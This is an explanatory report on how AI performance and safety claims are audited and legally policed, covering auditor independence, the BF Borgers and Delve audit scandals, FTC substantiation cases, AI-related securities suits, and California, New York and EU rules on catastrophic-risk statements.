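Evaluators disclosed more about limitations (average score 1.30) than about assumptions (0.56). Even so, Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 system card discussed limits on what the company had tested, such as OpenAI's lack of classified information, but not substantial weaknesses in its procedures. Disclosure also varied within companies, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

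The scores measure only how much the evaluators disclosed. An evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. Reporting may also have improved since February 2025.

### When the audited company pays

Under the proposal, developers could pay for their own AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, but someone else would have to pay for AAL-3 audits. Brundage and colleagues want fees never to depend on results, lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and auditors to disclose financial ties. Even under these rules, an auditor may soften a finding in the hope of being hired again.

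Other professions limit an auditor's financial dependence on one client by capping that client's share of the auditor's annual fees, typically at 10% or 15%. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist firm might never find seven. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

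Changing who pays would not make auditors fully independent, because they also need the developer's permission to see its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews. It did not, but an evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be tactful. Auditors should at least tell readers about such pressures, for example by writing, "The company paid us $400,000, which was 30% of our income this year. It could correct factual errors in this report but could not block publication."

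Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They also called for a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to accredit and inspect AI auditors.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was subject to the PCAOB's standards. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

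The SEC found that, at Borgers's direction, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed only the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody carried out. The firm's work was used in filings from 369 clients, and at least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. In its audit reports for more than 500 filings, the firm falsely stated that the audit had met those standards.

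The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising as accountants before the SEC. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The false statements in these audit reports were about the audits themselves. Some of the clients' accounts may have been accurate, but the firm had no basis for vouching for them, so its opinions were still overclaims.

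The standard wording gave investors no warning, but the volume of work might have raised suspicion. More than 1,500 filings in 30 months averages more than two per working day, and Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024). The SEC credited its own staff with exposing the fraud and brought charges more than three years after the first filing.

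The lower AI Assurance Levels offer little protection against an auditor like BF Borgers, because they mostly concern whether a developer could mislead an honest auditor. Reading BF Borgers's working papers would not have been enough, since the firm had fabricated them. A reviewer would have had to compare them with the previous year's or ask clients whether the recorded meetings had happened. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access.

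### Delve

Delve says its software uses AI to help companies show that they meet security and privacy standards. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report to show buyers. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

The accusations against Delve began in December 2025, when an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of its clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed that someone had exposed the spreadsheet by mistake but called the email's claims false. He told clients that the leak had "no impact to the validity of your audit report".

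Some of Delve's clients compared notes and analysed the leaked files, and on 19 March 2026 one of them published the results under the pseudonym DeepDelver. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, that audit firms signed them without real checks, and that Delve supplied customers with invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.

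The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about security software. This figure covers only one sentence, from the description of the client's own security, so it doesn't prove that the reports were nearly identical, as press accounts often suggest. Companies that use the same template will share many such sentences, even if an auditor checks each one properly.

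Two other findings are harder to explain:

- **Results before evidence:** Some drafts already contained the auditor's test results and final opinion, although the client had not yet supplied its description of the company or its signature.
- **Identical test results:** All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles. If each client had a 95% chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be less than two in a million. The reports also shared a missing word, in the phrase "because there no security incidents".

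These findings strongly suggest that someone wrote the results in advance. Many of the leaked files were drafts, so the findings do not establish what the auditors eventually signed. Establishing that would require the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

Delve denied the central allegation. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), the company said, "We have never signed an audit report," and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the final reports. It described itself as an automation platform that gives auditors templates. Development Corporate described further leaked material that appears to contradict this, including a screenshot of an internal tool labelled "Report Generator". DeepDelver had found the licence number of an audit firm, Accorp, already printed in the drafts. Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve.

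In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards. He admitted a problem with quality but not fraud. The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an investor in Delve, dropped the company at around the same time, but this is not a finding of wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, no regulator, court or professional body appears to have published a finding about Delve's reports, so the accusations remain allegations.

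Customers who passed the reports on may also face consequences. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. At least one public company reportedly cited a Delve-based SOC 2 report in its SEC filings, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

According to DeepDelver, the price should have been a warning. Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testing, that would be only $30 an hour. The customer got an automated scan instead, and admits it stayed silent when Delve's software indicated to prospective buyers that the full test had taken place. Some buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, but others asked for the penetration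 test results, and the customer lost several of those deals because it had nothing to show them.

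## Advertising law and unsupported AI claims

American regulators have acted against several companies for AI claims the companies could not support. Most of these cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company can break this law even if nobody has shown its claim to be false, so the law covers many overclaims as well as lies.

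### A reasonable basis

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC first set out this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn lotion and explained it in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold. What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the claim, the cost of testing, the benefit of a true claim, the harm from a false one, and what experts in the field would expect. The triage vendor would therefore need better evidence than a company whose program reads leases, because missing an emergency usually does more harm than overlooking a clause in a lease.

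Advertisers can raise the standard of evidence they must meet by describing their evidence. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim, even if weaker evidence would have been enough without those words. It must also have any evidence that its wording implies. A percentage usually implies a measurement, because a customer who reads "98% accurate" will assume that someone tested the product on suitable material and counted the errors.

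Advertisers need no evidence for boasts that nobody could check, such as "the friendliest assistant in the world". A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to delete a number from an advertisement instead of paying for a test to support it, which protects the company legally but leaves customers less informed.

The FTC has used the same deception test since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). It has three parts:

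1. The company says something, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead customers.
2. The test considers how a customer acting reasonably would understand it.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy.

Customers reasonably assume that a company has grounds for the facts it states, so the FTC does not have to show that an unsupported claim was false. It also does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a vendor advertises its AI lease reader for French leases but has never tried it on them, the advertisement falsely implies that the vendor has grounds for the claim. Later evidence does not undo the violation, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to act.

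### Two percentages

Workado sells a program that tries to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing material. In tests on non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

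Workado could have checked its figure with a fairly small test. Measuring an accuracy of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 texts, drawn at random from the kind that customers submit. A claim about "all types" of text would need a sample of each type. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it. Lack of substantiation would have been enough to support the FTC's case even if nobody had run the tests that produced the 53% figure.

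In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be too strong. The 53% figure in the official analysis covers only AI-written text, and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the texts that people wrote. If the program rarely did that, it was better than a coin toss, though still well below the advertised 98%.

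Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

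By the rule of three, an upper bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe hallucinations. Someone would also have to check each summary against the patient's record carefully enough to notice a severe hallucination. Hospitals could not tell from the advertised rate alone how many summaries had been checked or which errors counted as severe.

### "Zero", "all" and "any"

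IntelliVision makes facial recognition software, mainly for home security systems. The company claimed "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered versions of those images, according to The Record's *FTC settles with facial recognition technology company for deceptive marketing*. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from NIST also undermined the company's claims. The FTC also said IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system.

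No test could have established "zero" bias. Suppose that in a test the software wrongly rejected 1% of 10,000 men and 1% of 10,000 women. The true rates could still differ by almost 0.3 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of the error rate. IntelliVision could have claimed at most that any difference was probably smaller than 0.3 percentage points.

Evolv sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the FTC alleged that Evolv advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut staffing costs by 70%. In practice, the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing, and often raised alarms over harmless items.

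Evolv also insisted that it sold a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* notes that Evolv denied wrongdoing.

accessiBe claimed that its AI-powered plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. In a January 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to fix basic parts of some customers' websites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

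A single failure disproves a claim of "all" or "any", so customers can discover these overclaims themselves. They cannot disprove "98%" that way, because a system that succeeds 98% of the time still fails sometimes.

### A service that did not listen

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold an advertising service called "Active Listening". They claimed that it used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices in real time and target local advertisements. They also claimed that those people had opted in. The news site 404 Media drew attention to this marketing in December 2023.

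The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It also alleged that no one had opted in, because the firms were counting people who had only clicked through an app's compulsory terms of service. Even if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without proper consent would have broken the law.

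The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of supplying Cox with misleading sales material. An AI vendor that writes claims for a reseller to repeat could face the same accusation, even if it never speaks to the final customer.

### What later claims need

All six cases ended in settlements, so no court has decided how much evidence these claims needed.

| Company | Payment | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
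| Workado | None | Hold evidence for claims about its detection products and tell customers about the settlement |
| IntelliVision | None | Do not misrepresent accuracy or bias, and test before making such claims |
| Evolv | None | Make no unsupported claims about detection, and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 |
| accessiBe | $1 million | Do not claim that an automated product makes websites compliant without evidence |
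| Cox and two other firms | $930,000 in total | Do not misrepresent the service, its use of voice data, people's consent or its geographic targeting |
| Pieces | None | Explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check it |

Workado's order, which lasts 20 years, is the most explicit about timing. According to CyberScoop, the company must have evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. This suits AI products, because last year's test may not support a claim about this year's version. The evidence must also be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed order required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making the claim.

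The FTC has not specified how large or representative a test must be. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about both training and testing. A vendor must therefore judge for itself what a reasonable expert would accept.

The Pieces settlement gives hospitals more useful information than a ban on false claims would, because a hospital that knows how the company counted severe hallucinations can decide whether to trust the rate. But the disclosure duty lasts only five years and does not bind other vendors of similar software.

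The Cox orders, which the FTC made final on 26 August 2026, also run for 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). As the FTC summarises them, they ban misrepresentations but do not require the firms to hold evidence for each claim. That makes sense because the service did not exist, so better testing was not the remedy.

### Why the sums are small

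Four of the six settlements required no payment. A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. The FTC sued Evolv under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that this section does not let the agency obtain refunds for customers. A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, and the money from the Cox case goes to the company's misled customers.

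Once a company is under an FTC order, each later violation can cost it up to $53,088, so 100 advertisements counted as separate violations could cost up to about $5.3 million. Before then, a company may lose more from customers leaving than from the settlement itself. For Evolv, the schools' right to cancel multi-year contracts was probably more worrying than a modest fine.

Canada has a similar rule but can impose larger penalties. Under its Competition Act, a company may not make a claim about a product's performance without an "adequate and proper test", and must prove that it ran one. In 2013, an Ontario court considered an advertisement in which the telephone company Rogers claimed "fewer dropped calls" on its Chatr service. The judge found that the claim was not false, but that Rogers had not tested it properly in some cities before advertising there. Rogers later had to pay C$500,000.

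Canadian courts can now order a company to pay up to C$10 million for a first violation, or three times what it gained if that is more. If nobody can reasonably calculate the gain, the limit can rise to 3% of the company's worldwide revenue. A large AI developer would therefore have a much stronger financial reason to test its system before making claims about it in Canada. But the Act does not define an adequate test for an AI system, so the developer would face the same uncertainty about how much evidence it needs.

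### The Rytr reversal

In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency should not punish a developer for making a general-purpose tool that other people might misuse. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the settlement order. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the agency concluded that the original case did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

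The reversal in the Rytr case shows that a change of leadership can undo an order meant to last for decades. It is weaker evidence about substantiation, because the case concerned what customers might do with the tool rather than an unsupported claim about how well it worked. Ferguson had backed the Evolv case, and described its first count as covering both "false and unsubstantiated claims" in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The FTC also finalised the Workado and Cox orders while he was chairman.

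### The dispute over "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026, the FTC released the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had requested a statement on the subject in an executive order about state AI laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency's earlier AI cases mostly concerned what a product could do, whereas this proposal concerns the goals a developer builds into it.

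The FTC argues that AI companies' advertising leads people to expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, and to rely on them for medical and financial questions. For example, xAI has called its Grok model a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A developer that secretly puts another goal ahead of accuracy would mislead these users. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains its model to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

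Developers could avoid liability by disclosing the other goal prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The FTC adds that obeying a state law does not excuse deception. It fears that Colorado's AI law could push companies to distort accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. It argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires companies to deceive customers.

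The proposal does not target ordinary hallucinations, which result from a model's technical limits, but a company that advertises a specific accuracy rate still needs evidence for it. Workado's errors may also have resulted from technical limits, yet it needed evidence for its "98%" claim.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data on what consumers expect in the same document where it reminds companies that they must substantiate their claims. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the agency does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

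The FTC can partly answer this, because courts allow it to infer, without a survey, what a clear advertisement implies. But here it attributes a single expectation to users of very different products. The three groups point out that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises.

People also disagree about what accuracy means. The three groups accept that accuracy can be measured for a diagnostic program with known correct answers, and that a chatbot's individual statements can be wrong, but they argue that the concept makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen makes the related objection that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems.

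In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. If, for instance, a hiring program underrates qualified women because it learned from biased decisions, correcting the bias should indeed improve its predictions of who will do the job well.

The three groups' main legal objection rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They accept that the FTC may police a company's claims about its product, but not the text the product generates. According to Techdirt, the agency declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news coverage. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's concern about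 conflicting state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing".

A narrower policy would avoid most of these problems. If a developer promised that its model put accuracy above every other goal, and its training instructions showed otherwise, the FTC could compare the two without deciding which political answers were correct. The three groups also suggest that benchmark results could substantiate claims that developers already choose to make. The benchmark would have to measure what the claim describes, which many benchmarks do not do well.

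The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. A final policy statement would tell companies how the agency intends to apply Section 5, though a court could disagree. It would not create new legal duties.

### Frontier developers under investigation

The FTC's settled cases mostly involve small or specialised vendors, but the agency is now looking at frontier developers too. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR.

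Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the FTC is examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. Neither ABC News nor CBS News identified the specific conduct, so it is not clear whether the FTC is examining the developers' safety claims. Zweifel-Keegan expects that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. Under the deception test, the FTC would have to show that a company broke a promise specific enough to mislead a reasonable customer.

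## Investor claims and catastrophic-risk statements

Companies also make claims about their AI systems to investors, who can sue over false ones. Investors have to prove more than the FTC does, since the FTC can act against a claim merely because it is unsupported. An investor who sues for fraud must generally show that a statement was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and that the investor lost money as a result. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, covers private companies as well as listed ones.

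### Fact, opinion, praise and forecast

Judges treat four kinds of statement differently. If the triage vendor were a listed company, it could make all four in an investor presentation.

| Kind | Example | When the statement can break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | "Version 1.0 flagged all 600 emergencies in our test." | It flagged fewer, or the vendor left out something that makes the figure misleading |
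| Opinion | "We believe the assistant is safer than current practice." | The vendor does not believe it, or misleads investors about its grounds |
| Vague praise | "The assistant is a game changer." | Almost never, because nobody can check it |
| Forecast | "We expect 200 hospitals to use the assistant by 2028." | The vendor knew the forecast was false and gave no meaningful warning |

The test for opinions comes from a 2015 Supreme Court case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that an opinion does not break the law just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can do so in three ways:

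1. **The speaker does not hold it.** An executive who privately thinks the assistant is dangerous cannot write "we believe it is safe".
2. **It contains a false fact.** The court's example, according to Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem*, is an executive who believes the company's TVs have the sharpest picture on the market and gives its patented technology as the reason. If the company has no such technology, the statement is false even if the executive sincerely believes the TVs are the best.
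3. **It leaves out important facts about its basis.** A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer could mislead investors, who would expect it to have asked one.

The third way matters most for safety claims. "We believe the risk of catastrophe is very low" implies that someone competent has assessed the risk. If nobody has, or if the assessors disagreed, the sentence could mislead investors even though the executive who says it believes it. But the company does not have to mention every fact that points the other way.

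The Omnicare case concerned registration statements, the formal documents that companies file before selling shares to the public. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* notes that the court thought investors were right not to expect off-the-cuff judgements in these documents. Investors might expect less care in opinions given in a podcast interview. In June 2023 a federal appeals court also applied the Omnicare test to fraud claims, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities and Derivative Litigation Quarterly Update* (2023).

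Under the U.S. Code, a listed company is not liable to investors for a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different result. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. These protections do not cover a company's initial public offering.

### Delphia, Global Predictions and Nate

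In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used its clients' data to predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that the company had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

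The SEC has more power over investment advisers than investors have over ordinary companies. It can act against advisers who were only careless, and its marketing rule requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate the facts in their advertisements. The law for advisers is therefore close to the FTC's substantiation rule.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate. The company had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger told investors the app worked without human help except in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. The SEC filed a parallel civil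 case.

The share of purchases that the software completed alone would have answered the investors' main question. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger kept this figure secret even from most employees.

Investors have made similar accusations in civil suits. GigaCloud, an online marketplace, said it used "complex AI software". In January 2025 a judge let investors challenge this claim because they had alleged, with support from former employees, that the company relied on manual calculations (Law360, *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals*, 2025). In 2026 a Delaware court refused to treat false claims about a working AI product as mere hype (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). Arguing that everyone exaggerates is a weak defence for claims that a product exists and works by itself, because such claims are among the easiest to check.

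### The two Upstart suits

Upstart uses AI to estimate whether people will repay loans, and earns fees mainly from the banks that lend to them. It told investors that its model was better than traditional methods based on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. In May 2022 the company cut its revenue forecast and disclosed that it was holding many more loans itself, and its share price fell 56% in a day.

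Investors sued, alleging that the model could not handle economic changes such as rising interest rates. In September 2023, a federal judge in Ohio dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The table draws on Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) and Mealey's *Statements That AI Lending Platform Is Magical Were Optimistic Puffery* (2023).

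| What Upstart said about its model | Ruling |
|---|---|
| It was a "fairly magical thing" | Dismissed |
| Its abilities would "shine" in periods of risk | Dismissed |
| It had a "significant advantage" over "traditional FICO-based models" | Survived |
| It could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems | Survived |
| It could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy | Survived |

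The judge considered the first two statements too vague to verify. The other three can be checked, for example by comparing losses on Upstart's loans with losses on similar loans that banks approved using credit scores. "Survived" means only that the investors may try to prove these statements false. The judge also had to consider what the executives knew. The *Consolidated Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2024), from a related suit, quotes a passage in which the judge counted "suspiciously timed insider sales" of shares as evidence that the executives knew the truth.

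The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that the judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action in March 2025. The investors filed an amended complaint that September.

A second suit, the *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), followed in April 2026. It concerns Model 22, which Upstart launched in May 2025 and promoted as more accurate. In November the company missed its revenue forecast and said the model had reduced approvals because it "overreacted" to signs of economic trouble. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about claims against company directors, reports that the share price fell by about 10%. The investor who sued alleges that Upstart had overstated the model's accuracy. By contrast, the model in the first suit had supposedly reacted too little to the economy.

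The word "accurate" may be part of the problem. Suppose a model ranks borrowers by risk better than any rival, but predicts that 8% will default when only 5% do. Because it overestimates the overall risk, it turns away people who would have repaid. A company that called this model "more accurate" could be right about the ranking and still mislead an investor who wanted to know how many loans the model would approve. "Ranks borrowers better than Model 21, but may reject too many in a downturn" would have been clearer.

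### How many suits, and how many survive

*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the economics consultancy CRA, counts 87 AI-related class actions from the start of 2021 to March 2026. CRA searched court records for terms such as "machine learning" and then read the complaints. Two people divided the cases between them, and a third reviewed their classifications.

| Year | AI-related suits | Share of all securities class actions |
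|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | 7% |
| 2022 | 13 | 7% |
| 2023 | 9 | 4% |
| 2024 | 23 | 11% |
| 2025 | 21 | 10% |
| 2026, first quarter | 7 | 10% |

Only 37 of the 87 suits accused a company of exaggerating what its AI could do. The most common accusation, made in 67 suits, was misleading investors about demand for AI products or the money they would bring in. Many suits fall into several categories. Seven alleged false claims about test results. One of these accuses Evolv, which makes security scanners, of publishing a version of an outside test report that differed from the private one, and of hiding its own role in shaping the public version.

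Other counts are lower. Cornerstone Research found 15 suits in 2024 and 16 in 2025 (Shikowitz, McCall and Massa, 2026, *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes*). CRA's definition is broad enough to include a suit against Reddit over the effect of Google's AI summaries on its traffic, which doesn't concern how well Reddit's own AI works.

None of these figures measures how often companies overclaim. Investors usually sue after a share price falls, and in CRA's sample the median company had lost 58% of its peak value. An overclaim that never hurt the share price would probably not appear in the figures.

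In their Law360 article, lawyers at Alston & Bird found nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge granted the motion at least in part. These rulings include both complete victories for companies and cases such as GigaCloud's, in which an important claim survived. Nine cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with judges denying the motion entirely in up to 28% of such suits.

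The Alston lawyers concluded that AI suits were no more likely than others to survive. Shikowitz and colleagues, whose firm represents investors, write that courts dismiss AI suits less often than other securities suits. The two groups may have counted different cases, and each conclusion favors its authors' usual clients.

### California's ban on misleading safety statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A statement can violate the law even if nobody bought shares or lost money.

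The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The ban covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety framework. Only these larger developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, so customers and rival companies cannot sue under the law.

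An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. Suppose a developer announces that its filter against biological weapons runs on all traffic, but it has never checked its contractors' accounts, where the filter is off. The executives may honestly believe the statement. Whether it was reasonable depends on how easily they could have checked, and looking at the logs would probably have been enough.

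The law is less suited to claims that are true but poorly supported. Suppose a developer writes that catastrophic risk is "very low" on the basis of a badly designed staff survey, and the risk is in fact very low. The FTC's substantiation rule could cover such a claim in an advertisement. Under SB 53, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the statement misled people about the evidence behind it. That argument would be easier to make if the developer had written "our tests show that the risk is very low".

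In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

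### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, focuses instead on what developers tell the regulator.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements covered** | Public or private statements about catastrophic risk and its management | Similar to California | Information that the developer gives the European Commission on request |
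| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines on developers of general-purpose models |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue in California and 3% in the EU. But the EU penalty for misleading information would apply to an exaggerated sentence in a blog post only if the company repeated it to the European Commission. European advertising laws might apply to the post itself.

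As of early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear how a court would interpret "reasonable under the circumstances", or whether "very low" is specific enough to be false.

### Does the law reward vague claims?

Upstart's investors could sue over "significant advantage" but not over "fairly magical". A company's lawyers might conclude from these cases that the safest approach is to remove anything checkable, add "we believe", and attach a long list of risks. If they are right, companies that try to write calibrated claims face more legal risk than those that don't.

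Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, give three examples that support this argument:

- **Technical terms:** Investors sued General Motors over claims about Cruise, its self-driving car company. The judge dismissed their challenge to "fully driverless" but not to "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition.
- **Opinion words:** A judge dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab partly because its executives kept saying "we believe", "we think" and "we feel".
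- **Warnings:** Tesla had told investors that self-driving technology was "highly complex". An appeals court held that such warnings made it harder to infer that Tesla had missed its deadlines through fraud.

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, expect some companies to become less precise as a result and call this unfortunate.

The General Motors case is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Law360, the judge dismissed the challenge to "fully driverless" because the companies had consistently explained that it meant only that no safety driver was in the car, and had disclosed that remote operators could help. At that stage, the judge let investors continue to challenge "the human out of the loop", a plain-English phrase the companies had not defined. Precision helped Tesla too. The appeals court noted that Elon Musk had claimed only that people drove more safely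 with the technology's help, not that the technology was safer than a human driver.

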